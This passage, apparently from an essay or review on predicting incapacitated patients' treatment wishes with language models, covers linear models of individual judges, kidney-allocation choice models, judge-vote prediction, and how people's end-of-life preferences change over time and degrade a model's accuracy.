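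These results provide little evidence about people with the least education, because only 2.3% of the participants, about 24 people, had not finished high school. The recruitment target was 10.6%. All the interviews were in English.

### Which records help, and for whom?

Most people will never give a two-hour interview, so it matters whether models can predict people as well from existing records. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested this with 500 people from the German household survey, which was not designed for building models of individual people. They gave three open models up to 766 of each person's answers and had them predict 183 other answers. Using the full record instead of demographic facts alone raised accuracy by about five points on average and the correlation across people by 0.22. The highest correlation was 0.59, close to the figures from Park and colleagues' interviews.

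This result looks encouraging for a proxy built from old data, but the questions were mostly about people's circumstances. More than half of the 183 questions concerned migration, housing or work, and only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Predicting circumstances is a different task from predicting judgments. A model can infer a good deal about someone's housing from their income and household size, and a proxy could often look such facts up.

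Adding the first 182 answers to demographic facts left average accuracy unchanged. Most of the improvement came from the next 364, and the last 182 added little. Randomly selected questions worked just as well as the questions on which people differed most, which Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected to be the most informative. A question can divide people evenly and still be unrelated to the one the model must predict.

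Choosing questions by subject seems to work better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* compared several kinds of record for predicting answers to a personality questionnaire. A selection of closely related information predicted answers nearly as well as the full record, and occasionally better, while demographic facts predicted them poorly. The study also found that a good average score can mislead. On 17 tasks from the Twin-2K-500 data, the models were 68% to 72% accurate overall, but most of their correlations across people were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, they were no better than random answers at telling which people would score higher.

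Text that people wrote for other purposes has so far been a weaker source. Di Cursi and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and three small open models could predict the personality scores of 125 people from their Facebook posts, typically fewer than 900 words per person. For openness to new experiences, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample. But two of the small models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. The Facebook users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that rated everyone as open would look accurate.

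GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest real openness scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, for whom it did worse than the random draws. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce their errors.

All four models are old, and a current one would probably do better. But the amount of text was probably not the main obstacle, since a fifth of one of Park and colleagues' interviews contained only about 1,300 of the participant's own words. An interviewer asks about religion, health and politics even if the participant wouldn't have raised them, while people post about whatever they feel like sharing. This is discouraging for predicting S's judgments, since nobody can interview S now. Even thousands of emails might contain only a few revealing remarks about illness or dependence.

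Someone who is still healthy could make a much better record. The evidence favours combining a fairly short interview with direct questions about the kinds of decisions a proxy might face. Even a long general life interview would not be enough. The script that Park and colleagues used includes questions about health problems, medical costs and vaccines, and one near the end about what the participant values most in life, but none about life support or dying.

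## Can a model learn how one person makes moral or professional judgments?

A survey answer is usually an opinion about a general question, but a proxy has to predict how a person would weigh the facts of a particular case, which is harder. The best evidence on whether models can do this comes from studies of people who make the same kind of judgment many times, such as clinicians, court judges and volunteers who decide which of two patients should get a kidney. S left no such record, and few patients leave one, so these studies mostly show what is possible with an unusually good record.

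### A linear model of one judge

Since about 1960, psychologists have fitted statistical models to the decisions of individual "judges", by which they mean anyone who judges many similar cases. They call the method policy capturing, or judgmental bootstrapping if the model then takes over from the judge. A researcher collects the judge's ratings of many cases, turns the facts of each case into numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and looks for the weights *b* that bring this formula closest to the ratings:

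rating ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

"Closest" means that the squared errors add up to as little as possible. The weights are the judge's policy.

Suppose a doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how likely patients are to return to hospital within a month. The doctor knows whether each patient has had an earlier admission and whether the patient lives alone. A patient with neither risk gets 20, one with only the earlier admission gets 52, one who only lives alone gets 38, and one with both gets 58. The best formula is

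rating = 23 + 26 × (earlier admission) + 12 × (lives alone)

This gives 23, 49, 35 and 61, each three points away from the doctor's real rating. Living alone added 18 points to the real rating for one pair of patients and only 6 for the other. That difference could come from slips, or the doctor may believe that living alone matters less for someone who has already been in hospital. A linear formula cannot express that belief, so its effect shows up as error.

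### Why the copy can beat the original

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. They rated 861 patients whose diagnosis was clear. Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had a correlation of 0.31. Overall, 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

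The explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired or distracted, and they rate the same case differently on different days. A formula doesn't. The "lens model" equation makes this precise:

*r*(judge) = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*r*(model) = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *r* is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judge's judgments and the truth. *R*ₑ is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the truth, and *G* is how closely the linear model of the judge agrees with that formula. *R*ₛ is how well the model predicts the judge's judgments. *C* measures any skill the judge has that linear formulas miss. If *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy equals the model's accuracy multiplied by *R*ₛ, which is less than 1 for any real person. For example, if the judge's accuracy is 0.40 and *R*ₛ is 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.50.

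In Goldberg's data, the averages were 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ, 0.77 for *R*ₛ and 0.08 for *C*. The first term for the judge comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. So the psychologists had a little skill that their models did not capture, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than that skill added. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes most of the inconsistency, and a model of the averaged ratings was no more accurate than the averaged ratings themselves (0.33 versus 0.35).

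*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) later supported the general finding. Across 249 judgment tasks pooled from 86 articles, the models were generally more accurate than the people they copied.

A formula can beat a judge without containing anything specific to that judge, so a model's success doesn't show that it has distilled an expert's wisdom. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that even linear models with random weights can beat real judges, provided each fact counts in the right direction. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives an example from university admissions. An equally weighted sum of applicants' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of them, compared with 0.19 for the admissions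 committee's own judgments.

A model can also predict a person's judgments well and the outcome poorly. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. A model of a typical expert matched the experts' ratings closely but barely predicted the actual yield, because the experts paid too much attention to the length of the ear. A model like this would be little help to a farmer, but it would suit a proxy, who needs to predict the person's own judgment. Under substituted judgment, there is no outcome like yield against which to check S's judgment about the feeding tube. For a proxy, the more relevant number from Goldberg's study is therefore 0.77, which measures how well the models predicted the psychologists' own judgments.

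### A policy and a next decision

A correlation of 0.77 means a typical model accounted for about 59% of the variation in its psychologist's ratings. Goldberg concluded from earlier research that linear models usually predict judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allows. If so, most of the remaining 41% was noise that no model could have predicted.

But this also means the model predicts the judge's policy, which can differ from the judge's next decision. Suppose the doctor arranges a home visit for everyone rated 50 or more. The patient with only an earlier admission got 52 from the doctor and 49 from the formula, so only the doctor's score would lead to a visit. If the extra three points came from the doctor's bad night's sleep, the doctor might be happy to accept the formula's answer. But if the doctor added them after noticing that the patient was confused about her pills,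 following the formula would be a mistake by the doctor's own standards.

Some psychologists saw no problem with this. Goldberg quotes Dudycha and Naylor, who concluded in 1966 that people tend to form good strategies but apply them erratically, so once researchers know a person's strategy, they should use it without the person. This advice is reasonable for sorting psychiatric patients, but much less obviously so for decisions that are the person's own to make.

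The conflict is less serious when the only goal is prediction. Nobody can predict a random slip, so a model predicting the next decision should usually give the policy's answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Deliberate exceptions are harder. A man who has refused every treatment for a year might accept one because his granddaughter is getting married next month. If the model has no information about the wedding, it will predict a refusal, and his long, consistent record will make it more confident.

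### Models of one person's moral choices

Moral judgments can't be checked against an outcome such as a yield or a diagnosis, so a model of them can be assessed only by how faithful it is to the person. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built individual models for a service that delivers donated food. Under their scheme, *WeBuildAI*, people affected by the service each build a model of their own views about fairness and efficiency, and the models then vote on their behalf. The designers want a policy, because the voting is meant to settle how the service should run in general.

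The most detailed work on individual moral judgment concerns kidney allocation. An early study by Freedman and colleagues combined everyone's choices into a single set of scores, although, as *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out, people's preferences varied greatly. A group including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer has since modelled each person separately. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants 60 pairs of fictional patients per session for up to ten sessions. The pairs differed in features such as years of life gained, dependents, drinking and past crimes. A simple model of these choices uses the formula from Cheng's treatment experiments, which adapts the linear policy to choices between two options. Here the options are patients rather than treatments.

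*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) fitted such models to 70% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. Accuracy averaged 90% for 15 people in one study and 89% for 40 people in another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Part of that accuracy comes from what people have in common, since almost everyone would rather help the patient with more years to gain, other things being equal. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear model to each participant and compared the models' answers to every possible pair of patients. On average, two people's models agreed on 80% of pairs in the first study and 78% in the second. By this rough baseline, a model fitted to a stranger would have predicted a participant's choices fairly well, and fitting the model to the participant probably accounts for around ten points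 of the 90%.

These participants had each made at least 300 choices, which is more than any hospital could ask of its patients. The small neural networks in *Who Gets the Kidney?* needed only 20 choices per person, and even simple decision trees fitted to the same choices were right 77% of the time. The language models, which saw these choices as examples in the prompt, scored between 51% and 64%. The examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58% to 64% but lowered GPT-4o's from 61% to 57%. Both models are now old, and a current one could write and run code to fit a regression, although the regression would then be making the predictions.

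### What the simple models leave out

To find out how people make these choices, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans while they decided between patients. Many assigned something like points, but half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Several cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or ignored waiting time unless the patients were otherwise similar.

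Suppose someone gives a patient two points for having dependents, however many there are. A linear model fitted to patients with zero, one or two dependents will assign one point per dependent. It will then favour a patient with two children over a patient with one, although the person sees no difference between them. That extra point could outweigh a real advantage in years of life.

Cousins and colleagues designed a model to avoid this. It transforms each feature, for example by reducing "number of dependents" to "any or none", and then adds up the results. It recovered such rules from simulated decision makers and predicted 89% of their choices, compared with 85% for a linear model. With real people, it barely improved on the linear model, scoring 90% in both studies while the linear model scored 90% and 89%. According to one participant's model, extra years of life mattered to that person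 only when a patient had no dependents. Even for that participant, accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%, well within the margin of error.

A model can misrepresent how someone reasons and still predict most of their choices, but it may fail on cases unlike the ones it learned from. If no patient in the training set had more than two dependents, the linear model would give a patient with six children an enormous advantage that the person being modeled never intended.

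Better formulas won't fix every problem that came up in the interviews. Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Four revised an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. That person may not have had a settled policy for a model to learn until the interviewer asked for one.

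### Predicting a court judge's vote

Supreme Court justices' votes are not easy to predict, even though the justices publish their decisions with reasons, often for decades, and so leave about as good a record as anyone could. In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a statistical model that correctly predicted 71.9% of individual justices' votes over two centuries, using only information available before each decision. In the second of those centuries, it beat a rule based on the most common outcome by nearly five percentage points. According to *DRAssist* (2025), Guimerà and Sales-Pardo reached 83%, but their method used the other eight justices' votes in the same case, so it could not forecast a vote before the Court ruled.

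*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict a justice's decisions from the justice's legal philosophy. A language model read each justice's past opinions and scored them on 14 dimensions, such as whether the justice relies more on natural law or on legal positivism (the view that law is whatever the proper authorities have laid down). Ten models then received this profile, the facts of a new case and the legal question, but not the justice's name, and predicted whether the justice would answer yes or no. Half the predictions were for the author of the Court's opinion and half for the author of the dissent in the same case, so a model with no profile would score exactly 50%.

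| Prediction | Authors of the Court's opinion | Authors of dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, average of ten models | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| With profile, average of ten models | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
| With profile, best model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |

Without a profile, the models nearly always gave the Court's answer. They may have reasoned well about the law, or they may have recognised the cases from their facts, since all the rulings date from 2005 to 2025. The profile made the models much better at predicting dissents, but on average they still got most of them wrong.

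A real court has more votes in the majority than in dissent, which changes how useful the profile is. If the averages in the table held for every justice and not just those who wrote opinions, the profile would raise accuracy from 64% to 69% in a 6–3 case. In an 8–1 case it would lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the models would expect dissents that didn't happen. Personal information helps most where people disagree, as it does with patients. But a justice's profile reduces hundreds of pages of argument to 14 numbers, and a model that read the opinions might do better.

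Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found stronger signs of individuality in 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges great freedom in these cases. Zambrano trained some models on one judge's rulings and a general model on many judges' rulings, then compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of real outcomes it found. The single-judge models scored up to 92.85%, while the general model scored 82.63% despite having 20 to 100 times as many rulings to learn from.

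That is impressive, but the highest score among many judges will overstate how well the method works. Children went to live with their mother in 67.3% of all the rulings, and a judge who decided that way 90% of the time would be easy to predict without any insight into that judge's reasoning. A fair test would therefore compare each model's accuracy with that of always predicting its judge's most common ruling. The facts also came from the written rulings, where judges may emphasise whatever supports the decision they have already made.

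### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

A language model can imitate how someone writes without predicting what that person would decide. In the best-known example, which Earp and colleagues cite as a precedent, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five for each question.

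"Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher" reports a test in which people tried to pick Daniel Dennett's own answer to a philosophical question from five options. The other four were written by a version of GPT-3 trained on his work. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

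This was a remarkable imitation for a 2020 language model, but the readers judged whether an answer sounded like Dennett. An answer could fool them and still take a position he rejected. Dennett said that he would endorse a few of the best machine answers and that a few others got his views wrong. The questions also covered subjects he had published on for decades, so the model could often restate an old position, whereas a proxy usually has to work out a new one.

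The same confusion could easily arise with a P4. If a model trained on S's emails used her jokes and turns of phrase, her husband might find its prediction that she would refuse the feeding tube very convincing. But as Park and colleagues' bullet-point summaries suggest, a familiar voice is little evidence that a prediction is accurate. To test the Dennett model properly, researchers would have needed to ask Dennett yes-or-no questions he had never written about, then compare how well the model and philosophers who knew his work predicted his answers.

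## How much do a person's judgments change after the record is made?

A record describes people as they were when they made it, but the decision comes later, sometimes by years. Suppose S wrote in an email at 19 that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, and told a friend at 25 that she would want doctors to try everything. There are at least four possible explanations:

- One of the remarks was a slip or came from a passing mood, and her settled view never moved. This is noise.
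- She changed her mind and would have kept to the new view.
- An illness or injury in between changed what she thought she could live with.
- She never had a settled view and said whatever occurred to her each time.

How a model should use the old email depends on which of these is true. If the difference is noise, the email is as good a guide to S's view as the later remark, and the model should average the two. If S changed her mind, with or without an illness, the model should give the later remark much more weight. Either way, that change is drift, meaning a change in a person's judgments after the record was made. If she never had a view, more of her writing won't reveal one.

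### Asking the same question again

The kidney-allocation studies measure noise fairly cleanly, because little is likely to happen in two weeks to change someone's mind about strangers' transplants. Boerstler and colleagues mixed six repeated cases into every session, changing the order of the patients and their features to make the cases harder to recognize. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people saw each repeated case up to 20 times. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three cases where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three divisive cases. Only five of the 52 never varied on any case.

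These percentages overstate how consistent people are, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Given the averages and the spread between people, two random answers from the same person on the same divisive case would differ about one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these changes. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the divisive cases, they took longer to give an answer that differed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). They also changed their answers most often when a model based on their other choices rated the two patients as nearly equal.

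In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people the same cases over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers conclude that these departures are more than random noise because they become more frequent as the case gets harder and as the person considers more features. But noise would produce much the same pattern, since it reverses close decisions more often than lopsided ones.

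People's judgments also showed some sign of real drift. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, a personal model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable on both counts. In three of four comparisons, the unstable group's error rate also rose with the number of questions since the model was trained.

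Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. A model should learn from their early answers in the first case and from their late answers in the second. Both explanations fit the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to ask people for their reasons.

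Researchers can at least separate noise from drift numerically if they repeat the question both on the same day and much later. Suppose a share *d*₀ of yes/no answers differ on the same day, a share *d*ₜ differ after time *t*, and the noise is independent of any lasting change. The share of settled answers that have really changed is then

*c* = (*d*ₜ − *d*₀) / (1 − 2*d*₀)

If 15% of answers differ when people are asked again the same day and 22% differ two years later, 10% of settled answers have changed. A study with no same-day repeat would report the full 22% as instability. But people may remember what they said an hour ago, which would make the same-day figure too low and the estimate of real change too high.

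### End-of-life choices over months and years

The kidney studies lasted only days. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles on medical choices over longer periods. Of these, 24 had enough data to calculate how many people or choices stayed the same, and in 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable. The studies' questions, intervals and definitions differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an overall average.

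In its discussion of personalized predictors, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) refers to research indicating that "only" 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences are stable. In most studies in the 2014 review, more than 70% of preferences were stable.

Preferences appear much less stable in the newer evidence. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. The reviewers conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of relying on wishes written down in advance.

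Part of the contrast comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, and took the highest figure where a study gave several. On this measure, noise alone makes people look more changeable the more often researchers question them. Suppose patients have a settled answer to a yes/no question and give it 90% of the time. The chance that someone gives at least one differing answer in *k* rounds is

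1 − (0.9*ᵏ* + 0.1*ᵏ*)

The calculation gives 18% of patients appearing to change with two rounds and 52% with seven, even though nobody has changed their mind. The studies in the review also had between two and seven rounds, and among the better ones, each extra round was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing, which is almost the same slope. This doesn't prove the changes were noise. But if people were steadily drifting, longer periods would probably show more change, and neither the time between rounds nor the length of follow-up had a clear effect. That analysis included only 15 studies, so it could easily have missed an effect.

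Individual studies also suggest that much of the change appears early. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, interviewed 104 patients whose doctors expected them to live six months at most. After one month, 81% still had the same preference between life-prolonging and comfort care, and 68% kept it throughout the follow-up. The changes had no consistent direction. If 19% of patients had permanently switched preference each month, the original answers would have been almost worthless within six months. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* found that 86% of older participants had not changed their preferences after 18 months.

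Auriemma and colleagues found that treatment preferences were generally more stable among inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. People with more education also generally had more stable preferences. Decisions to refuse treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept it, so an old refusal is usually better evidence of what a person would decide now than an old acceptance.

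### Does an advance directive go with steadier wishes?

In the 2014 review, people who had engaged in advance care planning had more stable preferences. But I.M. Matters (2012) reported that in a two-year study by Fried and colleagues, nearly half the patients were inconsistent in their wishes, and having a directive made no difference. Murali and colleagues also found no clear effect of planning. Of the two studies that looked at planning done before the research began, one linked it to more change and the other found no link. In three randomized trials, planning between rounds made no significant difference.

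Most likely, people with firm views are more willing to write them down, and writing them down does little to make them firmer. If so, the existence of a directive is evidence that its author's views are firm, which a predictor can use along with the instructions in it.

The most striking evidence of stability comes from people who had taken the trouble to record their wishes. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed Dutch holders of advance directives for six years, 4,463 from a right-to-die association and 1,263 from a Christian patients' association. Every year and a half, they asked those who had experienced an event such as illness or bereavement whether it had changed their views on the end of life. About 97% to 98% said their views were the same or stronger.

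This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds and did not compare their earlier and later answers. Someone whose views changed gradually may remember always having held their current ones. Among the right-to-die members, only 1% to 2% reported a change in each round, but 6% to 10% had altered a directive or written a new one. People can revise a form without changing their minds, so the gap doesn't show that those who revised a directive but reported no change were mistaken. But it suggests that a predictor's developers should ask people the original questions again instead of asking whether their answers still hold.

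S's doctors would find little about someone like her in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*. Most of the research it reviewed followed white older adults living at home in North America or Europe. Only three of the studies looked at how people want decisions made, so there is hardly any evidence on whether a wish to leave the decision to one's husband would last.

### Illness and mistaken forecasts

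Illness seems to make some people change their minds, but findings differ on how often and in which direction. Nine studies in the 2014 review looked at changes in health and found no consistent relationship with changes in preference. In Fried's study, patients whose health got worse changed their preferences more, although some patients in stable health changed theirs too. Murali and colleagues report that patients recently in hospital tended to switch towards wanting to die at home, while patients with poor well-being in another study tended to switch towards wanting to die in an institution. In a third study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

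Some of these changes may be very brief. Murali and colleagues mention a study in which researchers questioned terminally ill patients every 12 hours and found that their will to live rose and fell with their health and emotions. These were real changes rather than noise, so a record made on one bad morning could be out of date by the evening.

Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, shows more clearly which way judgments change. *Are patients accurate forecasters of their emotional response to medical conditions?* (Van den Bosch, Roos and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence on health and found that patients tend to overestimate how good life will be after their health improves and underestimate how good it will be after it gets worse. A healthy person imagining paralysis may think mainly of what they would lose and not of the friends, work and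 habits that would remain.

This could bias a record made while a person is healthy towards refusing treatment. If someone writes at 40 that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable, a model will predict that they would refuse an operation that would leave them in one, even though they might have been content in the wheelchair at 50. AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study in which 50 older people answered questions twice, 5 to 16 months apart. Their views of which conditions were worse than death were only moderately stable, and a person could go from rating a condition worse than death to rating it better than death in six months.

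But a wrong forecast of feelings doesn't always change a person's choice. People refuse treatment for other reasons too, such as religion or not wanting to burden their family, and some would refuse even if they knew they would adapt. This may partly explain why the studies of choices show no consistent effect of worsening health. Raising every healthy person's predicted acceptance of treatment by a fixed amount would therefore be a mistake.

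If S has no awareness, she can't get used to her condition or find it better than she feared. Her forecasts of how she would feel matter only if she might partly recover. She might have refused the tube because she dreaded severe disability, and she might have been wrong about how living with it would feel. Whether doctors should follow the view she held or the one she would have come to hold is a separate question from how well anyone can predict either.

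### When there is nothing to predict

Kim warns that a sizable minority of patients may have no preference. This is hard to test by asking one question twice, because the two sets of answers can match equally often whether some people answer at random or everyone occasionally makes a mistake.

More repetitions can distinguish these cases. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, some people gave the same answer to a divisive case every time, while others split their answers almost evenly. Someone who chooses one patient ten times out of twenty either has no preference or considers the two exactly equal. The difference hardly affects predictions of the next choice, but it might matter to the person, who could have thought hard about both patients and found no reason to favor either.

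Some people form a preference only when they have to choose, and may then keep it. That would explain why, in one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change. These patients had no earlier view to abandon, so it is a little unfair to call them unstable.

A predictor that gives only a probability can't show whether a person had a firm view or no view. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that S would refuse the tube. She may have had a firm view that the model can't identify, in which case her husband or an old letter might reveal it. But if she had no view, searching for one would waste time and could lead her family to mistake a guess for her wish, and the doctors would have more reason to decide based on her best interests. To tell these cases apart, a model would need examples of people answering repeatedly, or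 at least the option of saying "I don't know".

### How a model loses accuracy

Suppose a model matches a person's old answers to yes/no questions with probability *a*, and a share *c* of those answers has since flipped. The model is right about the present answer if it was right before and the answer stayed the same, or if it was wrong before and the answer flipped. If its errors are independent of the flips, its present accuracy is

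*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If a model was 80% accurate and the person has since reversed 20% of their answers, this gives an accuracy of 68%, as in the earlier calculation for hypothetical and real choices. Relatives also average 68%, but they were predicting current answers.

| Share of answers flipped | Model 70% accurate at first | Model 80% accurate at first | Model 90% accurate at first |
|---|---|---|---|
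| 10% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| 20% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 30% | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

More accurate models lose more accuracy when a person's judgments change. Once the person has reversed 30% of their answers, a model that originally led another by 20 percentage points leads by eight, so updating the record helps more than improving the model.

The formula underestimates a model's later accuracy if the changes in a person's answers are only noise. Suppose a model always gives a person's settled answer, and the person gives that answer 90% of the time. The model's accuracy will stay at 90%, because the old answers it missed were slips that the person will usually correct. But the person's answers to the same question on two occasions will differ 18% of the time, so the formula predicts that accuracy will fall to about 76%. Park and colleagues' results show the same underestimate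 in practice. Their participants changed about a fifth of their answers in two weeks. The best prompted simulation still matched 70.7% of the new answers, down from 72.8% of the old ones, when the formula predicted 64% or less.

Close decisions have a similar effect because they are both hard to predict and easy to reverse. Suppose that on half the questions the model is always right and the person never changes their answer. On the other half, the model is right 60% of the time and the person changes 40% of their answers. Overall accuracy is still 80% at first and the person still changes 20% of their answers, but accuracy on the later answers falls only to 76%.

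Real changes of mind can reduce accuracy more than the formula predicts. If the person reversed only answers the model had predicted correctly, accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. This might happen when a serious illness reverses someone's most consistent views, because the model predicted those best.

### Keeping a record current

The simplest precaution is to date every item in the record. Without dates, the record doesn't show whether S's email from age 19 came before or after the remark to her friend. The important interval is probably the one between each item and the day S lost capacity, since she has presumably had no experiences since then that could change her mind. A patient with early dementia may go on forming and revising views, so for that patient the interval keeps growing.

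Excluding old material would throw away useful evidence, because an answer with a 30% chance of having flipped is still right 70% of the time. If flips were independent, three such answers for refusing the tube would slightly outweigh one recent answer for accepting it that had only a 10% chance of being wrong. But the flips probably aren't independent. If S changed her mind at 23, all three old answers became wrong together, and the model should follow the recent one. Giving old items less weight is therefore better than deleting them or counting them the same as recent ones, provided the model treats several old remarks as one opinion.

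Asking the person again is the most informative remedy. If someone gives their settled answer 90% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it 97% of the time. Asking on different days reduces the effect of mood, and asking again after a year reveals drift. The study that AHRQ describes recommends updating directives when patients enter hospital, which would catch changes caused by a new illness in patients who can still answer. Many patients will already be too ill to answer, and others will be so frightened that their new answer is less reliable than the old one.

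An expiry date would force people to update their records, but there is no clear basis in the evidence for choosing one. If a hospital required at least 70% accuracy from a model that began at 80%, the formula would allow about 17% of answers to flip. Whether that takes two years or twenty depends on how fast that kind of person's answers change on that kind of question. It may be better to review records after major life events. In the Spanish-language questionnaire study of older people, new illness and the death of a relative were linked to changed preferences, and in the Dutch study, people who had lost someone had about 1.3 times the odds of having altered their directives.

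A predictor can also lower its confidence as its record ages, by applying the same formula to a probability. If a model gives a 90% chance that S's old answer was a refusal, and 20% of answers have flipped since, the chance that she would refuse now is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. This is below the earlier example's 90% threshold for withholding treatment, so the decision changes. Since refusals last longer than requests, the adjustment should be smaller for refusals. If 10% of refusals and 30% of acceptances flip, a 90% chance of refusal falls only to 84%, while a 90% chance of acceptance falls to 64%.

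Few of these remedies have been tested directly. Houts and colleagues showed that a model of majority choices could still predict better than surrogates after two years, but the majority choice can stay the same while individuals change their minds in both directions. Keswani and colleagues discuss giving recent choices more weight and using training methods that tolerate noisy answers, but they don't try either on their data. A useful experiment would start with people who have long, dated records, build models of each person from the record up to one, five and ten years ago, and compare the models' predictions with what the person says today.

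### When the model changes and the person does not

Predictions can also change when the developer replaces the language model, even if the patient's record stays the same. The new model has different training and may give the same email more or less weight. In the vaccination scenario, digital twins built from the same people's answers refused far more often on some models than on others.

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can still reverse many individual predictions. Suppose the old model is right on 80% of yes/no questions and the new one on 85%. They must disagree on at least 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 29% of questions, including 12% of all questions where the old model is right and the new one is wrong. Language models probably share many of their errors, so they should disagree less often than this, but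 their average scores don't show how often.

Developers can avoid this by keeping the old version, which is easier if they can download the model's weights than if a company may withdraw it. Otherwise, they could test both models on held-back questions that the person has already answered, and report which predictions changed and whether the new ones are better. They would also have to repeat any checks on how prompt wording affects the answers, because a prompt that worked well with one model may not suit the next.

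S has been in care for six months, and patients like her can live for years. If a software update at the hospital lowered the predicted chance of refusal from 90% in January to 70% in June, her family might mistakenly think that someone had found new evidence about her wishes.

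## Does it matter what evidence the prediction rests on?

A prediction can be accurate and still rest on what looks like the wrong kind of evidence. If a model gives a 90% chance that S would refuse the feeding tube because nine in ten married women in their twenties would, her husband could fairly reply that those are other women. Philosophers have turned this reply into two objections, one from the law of evidence and one about which reasons a patient would accept.

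### The blue bus

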